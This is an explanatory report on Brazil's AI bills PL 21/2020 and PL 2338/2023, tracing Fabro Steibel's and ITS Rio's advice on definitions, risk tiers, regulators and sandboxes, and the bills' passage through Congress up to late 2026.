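# Fabro Steibel and ITS Rio on Brazil's AI bills, PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023

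## The two bills, and who Steibel and ITS Rio are

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. Members of its Congress have filed bills for one since 2019, and two matter most. PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) began in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, and is a short text of principles. PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate and is far longer. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and lets regulators punish anyone who breaks its rules. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber had not voted on it by late November 2026.

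Fabro Steibel, a Brazilian technology policy researcher, runs the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) and has taken part in the debate over the AI bills from near its start. In 2022 he testified before the jurists the Senate had asked to draft a new text, and he later took proposals to the Chamber of Deputies.

### Steibel and the institute

Steibel studied media and public consultation before working on AI policy. He has a doctorate in media from the University of Leeds and did postdoctoral research on online consultations at the Universidade Federal Fluminense, according to *Fabro Steibel*, a biographical page from the Open Government Partnership. He worked for the partnership, an international alliance, as an independent researcher, and has taught new technologies and innovation at ESPM, a business and communications school in Rio. The e-Governance Conference's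 2024 speaker biography, *Fabro Steibel*, adds that he is a lawyer.

The World Economic Forum's *Fabro Steibel* describes him as an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society. The 2024 e-Governance Conference biography calls him an alumnus, so that affiliation had ended by then. He was a member of Brazil's National Data Protection Council when he testified in 2022, and the 2024 biography still lists the seat. The council advises the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. His seat is relevant to his comments on enforcement because the Senate's bill would put the ANPD at the centre of AI regulation. An advisory seat carries no vote in the authority's decisions, but it did bring him closer to its work.

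Columbia Global Centers' *ITS* describes ITS Rio as a non-profit association on the model of an independent think tank. It does research and teaching, including a postgraduate course in digital law. By its own account, it also presses governments and companies to safeguard privacy, free speech and access to knowledge, and wants Brazil and the Global South to share in the benefits of technology. It is a civil society member of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and advocacy groups, according to the Initiative's *ITS Rio joins GNI*. Recent reports on AI published in ITS Rio's own name include a design for a Brazilian AI safety institute and a study of supervised trials for AI products. These reports are separate from what its director tells a committee, even where the two agree.

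ITS Rio's reputation in Brasília owes a good deal to the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out the rights and duties of internet users and companies in Brazil. Two of the institute's founders, Ronaldo Lemos and Carlos Affonso Souza, were at the Rio law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas when the school helped the Ministry of Justice run the online consultation that led to the bill. The consultation began in 2009, before ITS Rio existed. The institute therefore inherited the practice of opening a draft law to public comment, along with the contacts from that work.

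Two foundations have published details of their grants to ITS Rio. Luminate committed $575,000 in 2017, for work on blockchain, open data and algorithmic accountability, and $900,000 in 2019, according to its *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant*. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $275,000 for work on quadratic voting, a method in which each extra vote for the same option costs more than the last, according to its *Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro*. It gave another $167,900 for a debate on "technodiversity", the idea that technology and its rules should reflect local values and cultures. The foundation's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro 2023* mentions AI regulation in its description of that grant, which ran from September 2023, when the Senate was working on PL 2338/2023, to June 2025, after the bill had reached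 the Chamber. The four grants total about $1.9 million over eight years. None of the descriptions names a Brazilian bill. They cover only these two donors, so they don't show whether anyone with a commercial interest in the law also funds the institute's work.

### What each bill would do

PL 21/2020 lists the values that AI in Brazil should respect. The lawyer Felipe Palhares summarised the bill when the Chamber passed it, in *Câmara dos Deputados aprova Projeto de Lei que cria Marco Legal* (2021). He names purpose, human-centredness, non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, security, and accountability among its principles. The most concrete duty in his summary is that those who develop or operate AI must make sure the data in their systems comply with the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018. The bill sets no penalties of its own. If a company's recruitment software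 kept rejecting women, the company would violate the non-discrimination principle, but a rejected applicant would have to rely on another law, such as labour or data protection law, for a fine or compensation.

The Senate's bill needs more vocabulary, and four terms come up again and again in the argument about it.

A law's *scope* is the technologies, uses and organisations it applies to. A tourist with a translation app and a bank that scores loan applicants with software both use AI. Rules on scope determine whether the law applies to each of them and to the firm that built the bank's software.

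*Risk tiers* are classes of AI use, from prohibited to low risk, with duties that grow with the risk. The tier depends more on the use than on the technique. The news outlet Brasil de Fato gave the example of face recognition, which can be low risk when it unlocks a phone and high risk when used on crowds in public spaces.

A *sectoral authority* is a regulator for one field. Anvisa, the health regulator, already oversees medical devices, so software that reads X-rays would naturally fall to it. Anatel regulates telecommunications. Some activities, such as running a dating app, have no such regulator. If the law covers AI there too, the body that has to supervise it is the *residual regulator*.

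A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised trial in which a company tests a new product under adapted rules. For example, a start-up might test a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency. It would run the chatbot in three clinics for six months before selling it nationwide, while the regulator watches and waives some paperwork.

PL 2338/2023 builds on all four. It gives rights to people affected by AI systems, including the right to know when they are dealing with one and, where the risk is high, to contest its decisions and ask for human review. Low-risk tools need only follow the general rules on data protection and fundamental rights. The bill does not list these tools, but Brasil de Fato suggests they are likely to include virtual assistants, translators and customer-service systems. Whoever runs a high-risk system must assess its impact. The bill classes autonomous vehicles as high-risk, along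 with systems used in water and electricity supply, entrance exams and other selection processes, policing, health and education. It bans uses that pose excessive risk, such as autonomous weapons and subliminal techniques that steer behaviour. It also bans real-time face recognition in public spaces, except in specified situations. Regulators can move a system between risk tiers as evidence comes in. Sanctions include fines of up to R$50 million per violation. The SIA, a national system for AI regulation and governance, is responsible for enforcement and brings together the sectoral authorities, with the ANPD as coordinator. There is still dispute over how much power the ANPD should have over the other authorities.

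The bill also has rules on copyright, which have drawn at least as much public attention as the tiers. It would allow the use of protected works for research, journalism and education if the source is legitimate and the use is non-commercial and does not harm authors. Developers would need prior consent to use a person's image or voice.

### From the Chamber to the Senate and back

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it on 29 September 2021. It then went to the Senate, which under Brazil's constitution could accept, amend or reject it. The Senate had two AI bills of its own, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021, and its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, asked experts to write a single replacement for all three.

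That commission of jurists first met on 30 March 2022. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), show 18 members, led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice. The law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur, the member who drafts the text. One member, Miriam Wimmer, also represented the ANPD. Steibel was not a member but took part as a witness. Two of the three phases in the commission's work plan were for hearing from people outside it, through public hearings, written contributions and an international seminar.

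Cueva told the meeting that Brazil had got past its hesitation over whether to regulate AI, and he gave PL 21/2020 part of the credit. He said the hard choice was how far the law should rest on principles. He pointed to the European Union's draft, which named certain risky activities in advance and put stricter rules on them. Ana Frazão, another member, expected colleagues to agree on aims and differ on how to reach them. Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar, was more cautious. He said the concepts were already settled when Congress wrote the Marco Civil and the LGPD, but were not settled in AI. He concluded only that this uncertainty was the reason to have a commission of experts, though one can also read it as an argument for principles, since detailed rules go out of date quickly in a field that is still changing.

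According to the Senado Federal minutes, the jurists had 120 days. They took more than eight months and delivered their draft in December 2022. In May 2023 Pacheco filed it as a new bill, PL 2338/2023, rather than as an amendment to PL 21/2020. This mattered because the house of Congress where a bill begins decides whether to keep the other house's changes. The Senate therefore has the final decision on PL 2338/2023, whereas the Chamber would have had it on PL 21/2020.

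On 15 August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee of senators to examine the bill. The committee considered nearly 200 amendments. After the party blocs reached a deal, it approved a text in a symbolic vote, which does not record how each senator voted. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, with a group of singers and actors present to press for copyright protection. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, told Brasil de Fato that the text secured a minimum of safety but that the Chamber should take up further amendments.

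### Where PL 2338/2023 stands

A special committee of deputies held hearings on the bill from May to September 2025. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week (O Dia, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). He said that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the committee's rapporteur, was still writing his report, and that a vote would depend on agreement with the Senate. That condition makes sense because the Senate has the last word and could reject changes that deputies had spent weeks on. By mid-July the leadership had put the vote off until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).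 Attached bills are considered together with the main one, so Ribeiro has to deal with them too.

The elections passed without a vote on the AI bill. On 23 November 2026 the columnist Matheus Leitão described it as stalled and blamed a group of deputies close to the large technology companies. He writes in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026) that they plan to delay both the AI bill and a separate bill on competition in digital markets for as long as they can, then strip out the contents and leave the difficult subjects to later regulation. His evidence is better for the competition bill. He names the industry associations that handed out letters against it and the deputy who celebrated when it was taken off the agenda, but he offers nothing as specific on AI. Ribeiro's unfinished report, the need for a deal with the Senate and the election year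 could explain much of the delay without any lobbying, though they don't rule it out.

Ten days later, the Chamber had passed the competition bill and sent it to the Senate, as reported on 3 December in Vilanova (2026), *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*. If the companies' allies were the obstacle, they could not stop that bill. The AI bill was still waiting, with little time left before the recess on 23 December. Motta had just announced three weeks of intensive voting before then, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities, according to Grandi (2026), *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*. The deputies elected in October take office on 1 February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill that came from the Senate survives the change of legislature, but a temporary committee does not. If the bill is still waiting in February,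 the new Chamber will have to form another committee or take the text straight to the floor under its urgency procedure.

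## 2020 to 2022: objections to PL 21/2020 and advice to the jurists

By mid-2022 Steibel had criticised the first bills in an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Brasil, "A regulação de IA está afobada no Brasil" (AI regulation in Brazil is rushed). ITS Rio cited the article in the written advice it sent to the commission of jurists on 10 June 2022. In *Contribuição para tomada de subsídios*, Christian Perrone (2022), then ITS Rio's head of law and government technology, lists the article's four objections without giving Steibel's reasoning. They concern the definition of AI, the category of "AI agents" and its fit with the LGPD, the rules on civil and criminal liability, and what an AI law would mean for the debate over data protection and public security.

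Nascimento, Souza and Oliveira (2021) observed in *A regulação da inteligência artificial e novos contornos para caracterização da responsabilidade* that the "AI agent" was a new legal figure. PL 21/2020 as first filed divided these agents into those who develop a system and those who operate it. The LGPD instead distinguishes between a controller, who decides what happens to personal data, and an "operator", who processes the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital that bought software to read X-rays would have been an operating agent under the AI bill but a controller under the LGPD, where the "operator" might be the company that stores its scans.

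The version the Chamber passed made fault the normal test for civil liability. Outside consumer cases and public services, someone harmed by a system would usually have to show that its developer or operator had been careless, which is hard for a person who cannot see how the system works. The law professor Anderson Schreiber also objected to fault-based liability at a hearing on 13 May 2022, according to the Senado Federal transcript, and Paulo Rená, in *Inteligência artificial e regulação*, called the bill's regime inconsistent and harmful. PL 21/2020 created no criminal offences, so the objection on criminal liability was presumably about an omission. Public security was another gap, because the LGPD exempts data processing done solely for that purpose and leaves it to a separate law, which Congress had not passed. An AI law that relied on the LGPD for its data rules would therefore have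 had few rules on police use of face recognition.

The bill spent 19 months in the Chamber, and the charge of haste fits 2021 better than that whole period. In 2021 it was under the urgency procedure, as a speaker noted in a Senado Federal debate that year. The Chamber held a hearing on 8 July 2021 and passed the bill twelve weeks later. The research manager Paulo Curado prepared slides for the hearing, titled *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 021/2020 Inteligência Artificial*. Rená complained that the Chamber had allowed little participation. He quoted the government's own AI strategy, which advised giving interested parties enough time to work out the main principles.

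The software industry association ABES (2021) took the opposite view, arguing in a manifesto that September that the debate had matured and it was time to move on. Critics had some access to the Chamber. Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, spoke at a hearing, and the group's *Nota Técnica* (2021) later gave deputies a table of suggested wording. No known record places Steibel or ITS Rio at the Chamber's hearings in 2020 and 2021. ITS Rio had answered a science ministry consultation, opened in December 2019, on the national AI strategy, but its documented advice to Congress on these bills starts in April 2022.

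### Steibel's testimony of 28 April 2022

The jurists' first public hearing opened with a panel on what the law should regulate. Cueva, their chair, asked whether the law needed a definition of AI. He also asked whether it should cover the technology, its applications or the risks of automated decisions, and what legislators should do about a technology still far from mature. Steibel was the only guest in the room and spoke first, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). He presented his proposals as ITS Rio's contribution.

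He began with a slide of a driverless vehicle that crosses a field and checks whether the soil is damp enough for sowing. The robot used at least three kinds of AI, none of them very risky. He then showed an exercise from MIT in which a driverless car must hit either a child or an older person. He said PL 21/2020 was designed very much around that sort of risk, and that framing the subject this way could leave innovation out.

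That is an odd criticism of PL 21/2020. Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021) listed freedom of business models and encouragement of self-regulation among the bill's foundations and principles. ITS Rio itself cited the bill's regulatory sandbox provisions six weeks later as a path worth exploring. The bill had few mechanisms for controlling risk, and it promoted innovation at least as openly as it addressed risk.

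Steibel's more specific complaints led to two proposals, which he called axioms. In *Dois axiomas para regulação de AI no Brasil*, the slides for his talk, Steibel (2022) presented the first as a choice between genus and species, and argued that the law should define particular kinds of AI and not AI in general. He was less strict in the talk itself, where he said Congress could adopt a general definition, such as that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as long as it also listed the kinds. He wanted to follow the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which had a short definition and an annex of techniques.

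He gave two reasons. Experts had disagreed about AI for at least 30 years, whereas people agreed on what a computer network was when Congress wrote the Marco Civil. A list would also protect innovation, because legislators could leave out techniques that did not need rules yet. He added that the first version of PL 21/2020 was based on a misreading of the OECD's work, because it defined the system and the agent but not the data or the data model. He compared this to imagining "Fabro" without everything he knows.

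Steibel acknowledged that a later version had dealt with the missing data. He did not mention that the text the Chamber passed also had a list. Its definition names machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical and search methods, largely the same groups as the European annex. But the Chamber put its list in the body of the law, so Congress would have had to amend the law to change it. The list was also open-ended, so it excluded no technique. Steibel wanted a list that was easier to change, but he didn't say who in Brazil could change it.

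His other axiom was that the rules should be graded. He objected to a single regime "without scale" and proposed a range from prohibited uses, through high-risk and certain specific ones, to uses that the state should encourage. PL 21/2020 told public bodies to keep their intervention proportionate to the risk, but it had no tiers. Steibel argued that the grading should be part of the law's structure.

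### Cattle, tyres and Brazilian conditions

In the discussion afterwards, he gave examples of very different uses that share a name. He said face recognition can identify sick cattle, and that China was building good technology for this while Brazil was not. If the law put heavy liability on face recognition regardless of its use, he said, Brazil would buy such tools instead of making them. "Autonomous vehicle" could mean a machine in a field or a car on a public road. He described the driverless trucks that companies had tried out inside sugar cane mills as a case between the two.

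His last example came from a visit to a bus garage in China, where a robot with a camera examined the tyres' surface. The garage could check its fleet every week instead of every six months, and Steibel said this had cut fuel use by 40%. He gave no source, and the figure is hard to believe, since good tyre maintenance normally saves a few per cent. The example holds without that figure, because a tyre scanner's mistake costs the bus company money and can create a safety problem, but the scanner isn't used to decide whether someone gets a loan or goes to prison.

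These examples make a good case for grading the rules by how a system is used. They don't support the list of techniques, and arguably count against it. A system that recognises a sick cow and one that recognises a suspect in a crowd may use the same kind of machine learning, so the annex would cover either both or neither, depending on whether it includes machine learning.

Steibel called for "total" adaptation of the European lists to Brazil. He said the annex reflected Europe's market, while Brazil's software industry was different, partly because of its use of open software, so universities and scientists should help rewrite the annex. He argued that the tiers also needed adapting because a use could be more dangerous in one country than another. He gave the example of police face recognition in a country with structural racism, and one of his slides linked to an article in the magazine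 piauí on racism and algorithms. He suggested farming as an area to encourage, where he saw available money, a need linked to the climate and many possible uses.

### The European proposal he relied on

Steibel was broadly right about the top levels of the European risk scale. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned some practices, including most live face recognition by police in public spaces. It defined a separate high-risk group, partly through a list of uses in an annex and partly through existing product safety laws. He said the product rules put toys and weapons in the same category. Toys were in it, but the proposal excluded systems made or used only for military purposes. A smart toy was high-risk only if the AI was relevant to its safety and the toy needed an outside inspection.

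He misdescribed the rest. His third category covered certain uses of personal data, but the corresponding rules in the proposal required transparency whether or not a system used personal data. Chatbots had to make clear that they were machines, and people who published deepfakes had to label them.

The fourth category was a bigger mistake. Steibel described a level for small providers and users, with easier access and cheaper documentation because their systems posed less risk. The proposal did offer small companies help, such as priority access to sandboxes and lower assessment fees, but because of their size. A three-person start-up with software for choosing job applicants would have received this help even though its system was high-risk. The actual bottom tier was minimal risk, where the law added no new duties, as Pesquisa FAPESP (2023) reported, but it did not subsidise systems for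 being low-risk. The "encouraged" tier was therefore largely Steibel's own idea, and a Brazilian law that adopted it would have needed to specify who received what support.

Steibel recommended two European devices, an annex of AI techniques and an annex of high-risk uses, but his examples supported only the second. In the final AI Act of 2024, the EU kept the annex of high-risk uses and replaced the annex of techniques with a general definition, based on whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list of techniques had excluded little, since its statistical and search methods covered a good deal of ordinary software.

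### Techniques or effects

Others on the panel already doubted that the law should start with a list. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais who had worked on the Marco Civil, warned that without a broad definition the law would leave dangerous gaps. He asked whether a law on driverless cars would regulate the vehicle, its vision algorithms, its voice controls or its behaviour in traffic. Clara Iglesias Keller, one of the jurists, asked whether the law should cover only machine learning. Almeida noted that the EU was trying to name the technologies, but said he was inclined to begin with their impacts. He also worried about the speed of the Brazilian process and about rules that would make it harder to respond to later technology.

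Ig Bittencourt of the Federal University of Alagoas went further and called any attempt to set the boundaries of AI a great risk. His team was building a low-cost phone tool that reads pupils' handwritten texts and gives them feedback, and had tested more than 80 algorithms for it. Developers also reuse components whose workings they cannot see. He said a driverless car could crash because its processor was too slow, not because of the AI. He wanted the law to focus on how a machine behaves and how that affects people. He cited an older medical system that gave a diabetic patient a fatal dose of insulin. It used hand-written rules, so a law limited to machine learning, the popular technique in 2022, would not have covered it.

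Loren Spíndola, who spoke for ABES, also wanted to regulate uses rather than the technology, but she was much happier with PL 21/2020. She thought its OECD-based definition worked well and praised the bill for excluding simple automation, since otherwise the law would apply to Excel. She favoured setting principles, paying attention to risk and regulating particular uses only when necessary. She warned, without giving evidence, that drastic rules would end the technology in Brazil and drive companies away. She also asked for a public consultation on the jurists' eventual report, which would have exposed the industry's preferences to the same scrutiny as everyone else's.

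ITS Rio addressed both sides of this argument in a written submission of 10 June, prepared in partnership with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society in Norway. Perrone presents the submission as a set of general points with a reading list. ITS Rio said that a single definition could cover too much, such as simple automation, or too little, and recommended the European annex because it would be easier to update. It also said that the law should regulate the effects of technologies, not the technologies themselves.

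The two recommendations are compatible if the annex determines whether the AI law applies and a system's effects determine how strict the law is. A cattle scanner and a police camera would both come under the law, but only the camera would be subject to heavy duties. This works as long as the annex is broad. But Steibel wanted to use the annex to exclude some techniques. The recommendations then conflict, since a system could do serious harm and still escape the law because of how its engineers built it. ITS Rio did not address that case. Given its principle of regulating effects, it could more simply have proposed a general definition with a list of uses.

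The focus on effects also led ITS Rio to ask the jurists to concentrate on what was unique to AI, since much of the harm AI can do is already illegal. A bank that refuses loans on grounds of race, for example, breaks the law with or without software, but an AI law might still be needed to give the rejected applicant a way to find out what the software did. ITS Rio pointed the jurists to its survey of existing rules, published that April (ITS Rio, 2022), which covered the innovation law, the Marco Civil, the LGPD, the national plan for connected devices, government strategies and rules for the courts.

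ITS Rio also recommended grading AI uses by risk, and contrasted a chatbot with live face recognition in public spaces. It said some uses might be dangerous enough to prohibit as a precaution. It did not repeat Steibel's separate tier for encouraged uses. Instead, it relied mainly on sandboxes and cooperation between regulators to promote innovation, which is closer to what the Commission had proposed.

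### Life cycle, inclusion and transparency

ITS Rio wanted the law to cover a system's whole life, from conception and research through development and use to later monitoring and refinement. It also asked the jurists to consider the data used to train and run the system. This makes sense for systems that change after release or whose faults come from their training data. But research has no effect on the public until someone applies it, so rules at that stage are hard to reconcile with the advice to regulate effects. The submission did not go into this detail, but lawmakers could ask developers for records and tests once they know they are building for a high-risk use, and leave basic research unregulated.

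Like Steibel, the institute wanted a Brazilian account of impact. It said many countries approached the subject through non-discrimination and diversity, but Brazil should also consider social and economic progress, and inclusion when government uses AI. Bittencourt's research shows why equal access to a tool may not be enough. He told the panel that an educational system can help two groups of pupils learn and still widen the gap between them, because one group gains more. A rule that only tested software for discrimination might not detect this.

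ITS Rio thought transparency should depend on the context. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs to know why the bank said no and how to challenge the decision, while an auditor needs the test results and information about the data. This approach helps only if someone can produce the information. Tanara Lauschner, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Amazonas, had told the April hearing that engineers often have to build a second model to explain an opaque one, and that the second can be opaque too. ITS Rio also wanted rights that gave groups, as well as individuals, some control over AI, in keeping with the balance of fundamental rights in Brazil.

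### Common rules and several regulators

Steibel did not discuss who would enforce the law in his opening talk in April, but the rest of the panel soon did. Spíndola argued that existing agencies were already doing the job. Her example was Linda, a Brazilian system that uses infrared images to help doctors detect breast cancer and draws on a database of more than five million pieces of information. She said Anvisa had examined its accuracy, transparency and stability, and had required a doctor to make the final decision.

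Estela Aranha, one of the jurists, asked what criteria Anvisa had used. She described, without naming it, a well-known American cancer program that its developers had trained on hypothetical cases from doctors at one leading hospital. Some of the treatments it recommended were not available in Korea's public health system. Aranha also said she knew someone whose breasts had been removed on the program's recommendation and who later learned that the operation had been unnecessary. She asked how anyone would have general confidence in AI if each agency set its own tests for data quality, bias and responsibility. She wanted common rules that each field could make more specific.

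Spíndola replied that training a system on such narrow data was irresponsible and that Linda was different. Even if so, that doesn't answer Aranha's question of how a regulator would know. Aranha's common rules are also compatible with Steibel's objection to a single regime, because he opposed one level of obligation for every use, while she opposed a different standard of trustworthiness in every agency. A tiered law can set the same tests for all high-risk systems and let Anvisa decide how those tests apply to a mammogram.

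Fabrício da Mota Alves, another of the jurists, asked whether a central body could at least harmonise the agencies' work. Almeida thought the question made sense because AI spans the agencies' fields, but he doubted that Brazil could staff a new agency, citing the ANPD's difficulties in getting started. He preferred to spread the work among existing regulators, and still did three years later, when Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) praised the Senate's bill for using institutions the country already had.

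ITS Rio took the same position in its submission. It expected enforcement to need several kinds of rules and several bodies, and asked that the law promote coordination among them. It cited the Marco Civil and Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, in which government, companies, researchers and civil society take part, as models for building the system. The advice did not specify who would be the residual regulator or who would decide when two agencies disagreed.

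The institute was more definite about sandboxes, which it wanted regulators to run together because one AI product can raise questions for several agencies. The start-up with the patient-sorting chatbot, for example, might need Anvisa to check the product's medical safety and the ANPD to check its handling of health records. In a joint trial, the company could settle both before selling the product, instead of satisfying one agency and then learning that the other required a redesign. ITS Rio pointed to British practice and suggested leaving room for trials that involved regulators in other countries. It thought the law should recognise and support such trials but did not have to set out the procedure.

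## 2023 and 2024: the jurists' draft becomes the Senate's bill

The jurists approved their draft unanimously on 1 December 2022 and sent it to Pacheco five days later with a report of about 900 pages. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) lists Steibel as ITS Rio's representative on the first panel and quotes both of his proposals, on defining the kinds of AI and grading the rules. It also quotes a "Carlos Affonso", almost certainly ITS Rio's co-founder Carlos Affonso Souza, who wanted the law to put principles into practice.

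The institute also gave the commission written advice. Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a digest of the 102 written contributions, quotes ITS Rio's view that the bill should focus on what is unique about AI's effects. The digest bears the name of Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, a Senate adviser who was also one of the 18 jurists.

None of this shows that Steibel or ITS Rio changed the text. The final report calls grading by risk the dominant position at the hearings and quotes 13 speakers in favour of it, including Steibel. In their covering letter, the jurists explain their main choices without mentioning him or the institute. They warn against transplanting foreign law to Brazil, as Steibel had in April, but credit the warning to experts at the commission's international seminar in June.

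### The draft and the advice

The jurists' draft defines AI in one sentence, as a computer system with some autonomy that infers how to reach given objectives and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. It limits the methods to machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge representation. The list is closed, as Steibel wanted, and omits the statistical and search methods in PL 21/2020. But it is in the body of the law rather than in the annex that Steibel and ITS Rio wanted, so only Congress could change it. The wording is close to the negotiating position that EU governments adopted on 6 December 2022, the date on the jurists' letter. Drafts of the EU position had been circulating for months.

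The draft also kept the category of "AI agents" that Steibel's article had criticised, now divided into suppliers and operators, so the mismatch with the LGPD's terms remained. The draft exempted personal, non-professional use, so the tourist with a translation app would have no duties.

ITS Rio had said that some uses might be dangerous enough to prohibit as a precaution. The jurists' draft banned systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerable groups to make people harm themselves. It also banned public bodies from using a universal score of people's behaviour to decide, unfairly or disproportionately, who gets services. Police could use continuous face recognition in public spaces only after Congress passed a specific federal law allowing it, and then only with a judge's authorisation in an individual criminal case. The jurists wrote in their letter that many contributions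 had pointed out the danger, so ITS Rio was one of several contributors to raise it.

The 14 high-risk purposes in the draft include recruitment, credit scoring, border control and help for judges. Autonomous vehicles are high-risk only when their use could injure people, which fits Steibel's argument about machines in fields. A robot alone in a field would probably avoid the heavier duties that a car on a public road would face. A driverless truck at a sugar cane mill might face them too, depending on who works nearby. But the draft makes every application "in the area of health" high-risk, whether or not it could injure anyone. Read literally, that includes software that reminds patients of appointments.

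The rules for updating this list were close to what ITS Rio had wanted for its annex. The authority in charge of the law could add any prohibited or high-risk use that met at least one of nine criteria, such as the number of people affected or how hard the harm would be to reverse, without going back to Congress. It would first have to consult the public and any regulator for the sector, and study the likely impact. But the article mentions only new uses and gives the authority no clear power to remove existing ones, so Congress might have to amend the law to take the appointment software off the list.

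The draft differed most from Steibel's advice in its treatment of the lowest-risk systems. He had wanted a tier of uses that the state would encourage, but the jurists wrote duties that applied to every AI system. Before selling a system, the supplier had to assess its risk and keep a record. All suppliers and operators needed internal processes for transparency, bias, data protection and security. Even the company behind Steibel's tyre scanner would have had to meet these requirements. The authority could simplify some of them for small companies and start-ups, but as in Europe this depended on the company's size. The general duties were partly in line with ITS Rio's own advice, since it had asked for a law that covered a system's whole life, and the draft applied them from conception to withdrawal.

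The jurists' draft allowed the central authority to authorise sandbox trials but did not oblige it to. Companies would have to show what was new about their product and how they would wind the trial down, and they would remain liable for harm to others. ITS Rio had wanted regulators to run trials together, but under the draft an agency that ran its own trial would inform the central authority, which could comment. The draft did not provide for trials with foreign regulators.

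### The Senate committee and "the middle way"

PL 2338/2023 has the same number of chapters and articles as the jurists' draft. Pacheco (2023) opens *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* with the jurists' wording. Eduardo Gomes (2024), the rapporteur of the Senate AI committee, confirms in *Parecer* that the bill took over most of their text.

ITS Rio is not on the opening speaker lists of two hearings on subjects it had written about. Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) covers definitions and principles, and its *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) covers regulatory models and sandboxes. The committee held other hearings, and the institute may have spoken at one of those.

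At the hearing on definitions and principles, Fernando Malerbi of the Brazilian Diabetes Society explained why a single category for health could be too crude. An app that estimates the nutrients in a photographed meal and software that checks the retina for disease can both be wrong, but an error in the retinal check can cause someone to lose their sight. He wanted the rules to distinguish between these two uses, and between software that decides alone and software that assists a doctor.

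Steibel spoke at the Senate on 26 March 2024. In the slides for *O caminho do meio* ("the middle way", 2024), he summed up his argument as a formula in which regulating AI, carrying out the national AI strategy and passing other laws together lead to more jobs. He described Brazil as behind in the digital market, with slow growth in technology jobs and little support for small companies and start-ups, citing a forthcoming government advisory council plan for 2030.

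The slides don't explain how much each part of the formula would contribute or why regulation would create jobs. One slide includes the question of what we do not know about AI and work, which could fairly be applied to the formula. A clear law might make investors more confident, but compliance costs could discourage hiring. The case for the national strategy and other laws is easier to make, because they can fund research, training and infrastructure.

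He was more persuasive on Brazilian innovation. His examples were a University of Campinas chatbot built for Brazilian language and culture, a start-up working to reduce the overuse of antibiotics, and Hilab, a company that offers blood tests. He argued that AI innovation was not a synonym for big tech and that it meant giving more people access to their rights. But if the antibiotics and blood-test products used AI, the bill would have classed them as high-risk health applications, so a tier for harmless uses would not have helped them. They needed affordable ways to meet strict rules, and another of his slides warned against putting equal duties on large and small companies.

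He also asked whether the law should define risks in an open or a closed way, and warned senators not to forget the "European puzzle". He probably meant that the AI Act is only one of several European laws on data and digital markets. Copying only that act would leave Brazil without the others.

### ITS Rio turns against fixed tiers

Gomes released a new version of the bill on 24 April 2024 and asked for comments by 8 May. ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), finished on the day of the deadline, proposed rebuilding the text around competition, risk control and innovation. ITS Rio complained that the bill had almost nothing on jobs or on large companies buying up new companies. It wanted faster antitrust procedures, software to monitor AI markets, and retraining for workers.

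The biggest change from 2022 concerned risk. That year, both Steibel and ITS Rio had recommended risk grading to the jurists, but in 2024 the institute asked senators to drop tiers set in advance. It argued that the bill defined risk in three ways that could conflict: by the features of a use, by its field and by a company's place in the supply chain. It also argued that legislators could not foresee how people would understand the technology a few years later. It proposed regular reviews of AI uses in each sector instead, with grades and duties based on evidence.

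It still wanted stricter rules for riskier uses, but no longer wanted Congress to set the risk levels. Malerbi's two diabetes tools show the appeal of this approach, since a health regulator could distinguish between them better than Congress could with a list in a statute. But until a regulator finished its review, a dangerous product could be on sale with no special duties. Recruitment software poses a further problem because it belongs to no regulated sector.

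ITS Rio also wanted evidence of the probability and severity of harm before Congress classed a use as prohibited or high-risk. In 2022 it had accepted precautionary bans, which come before the evidence is complete. Evidence can also depend on the law requiring companies to look for it. If an employer does not have to test its hiring software for bias, a regulator may never learn that the software rejects more black applicants.

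The note's argument about low-risk uses was stronger. By its count, the new text put more than 20 obligations on everything below the high-risk tier. It cited the federal audit court, which had warned that the main AI bills could hold back innovation and had suggested a more flexible approach. It also repeated Steibel's claim that European law had provisions to promote low-risk uses, though the AI Act mainly encourages voluntary codes of conduct for them.

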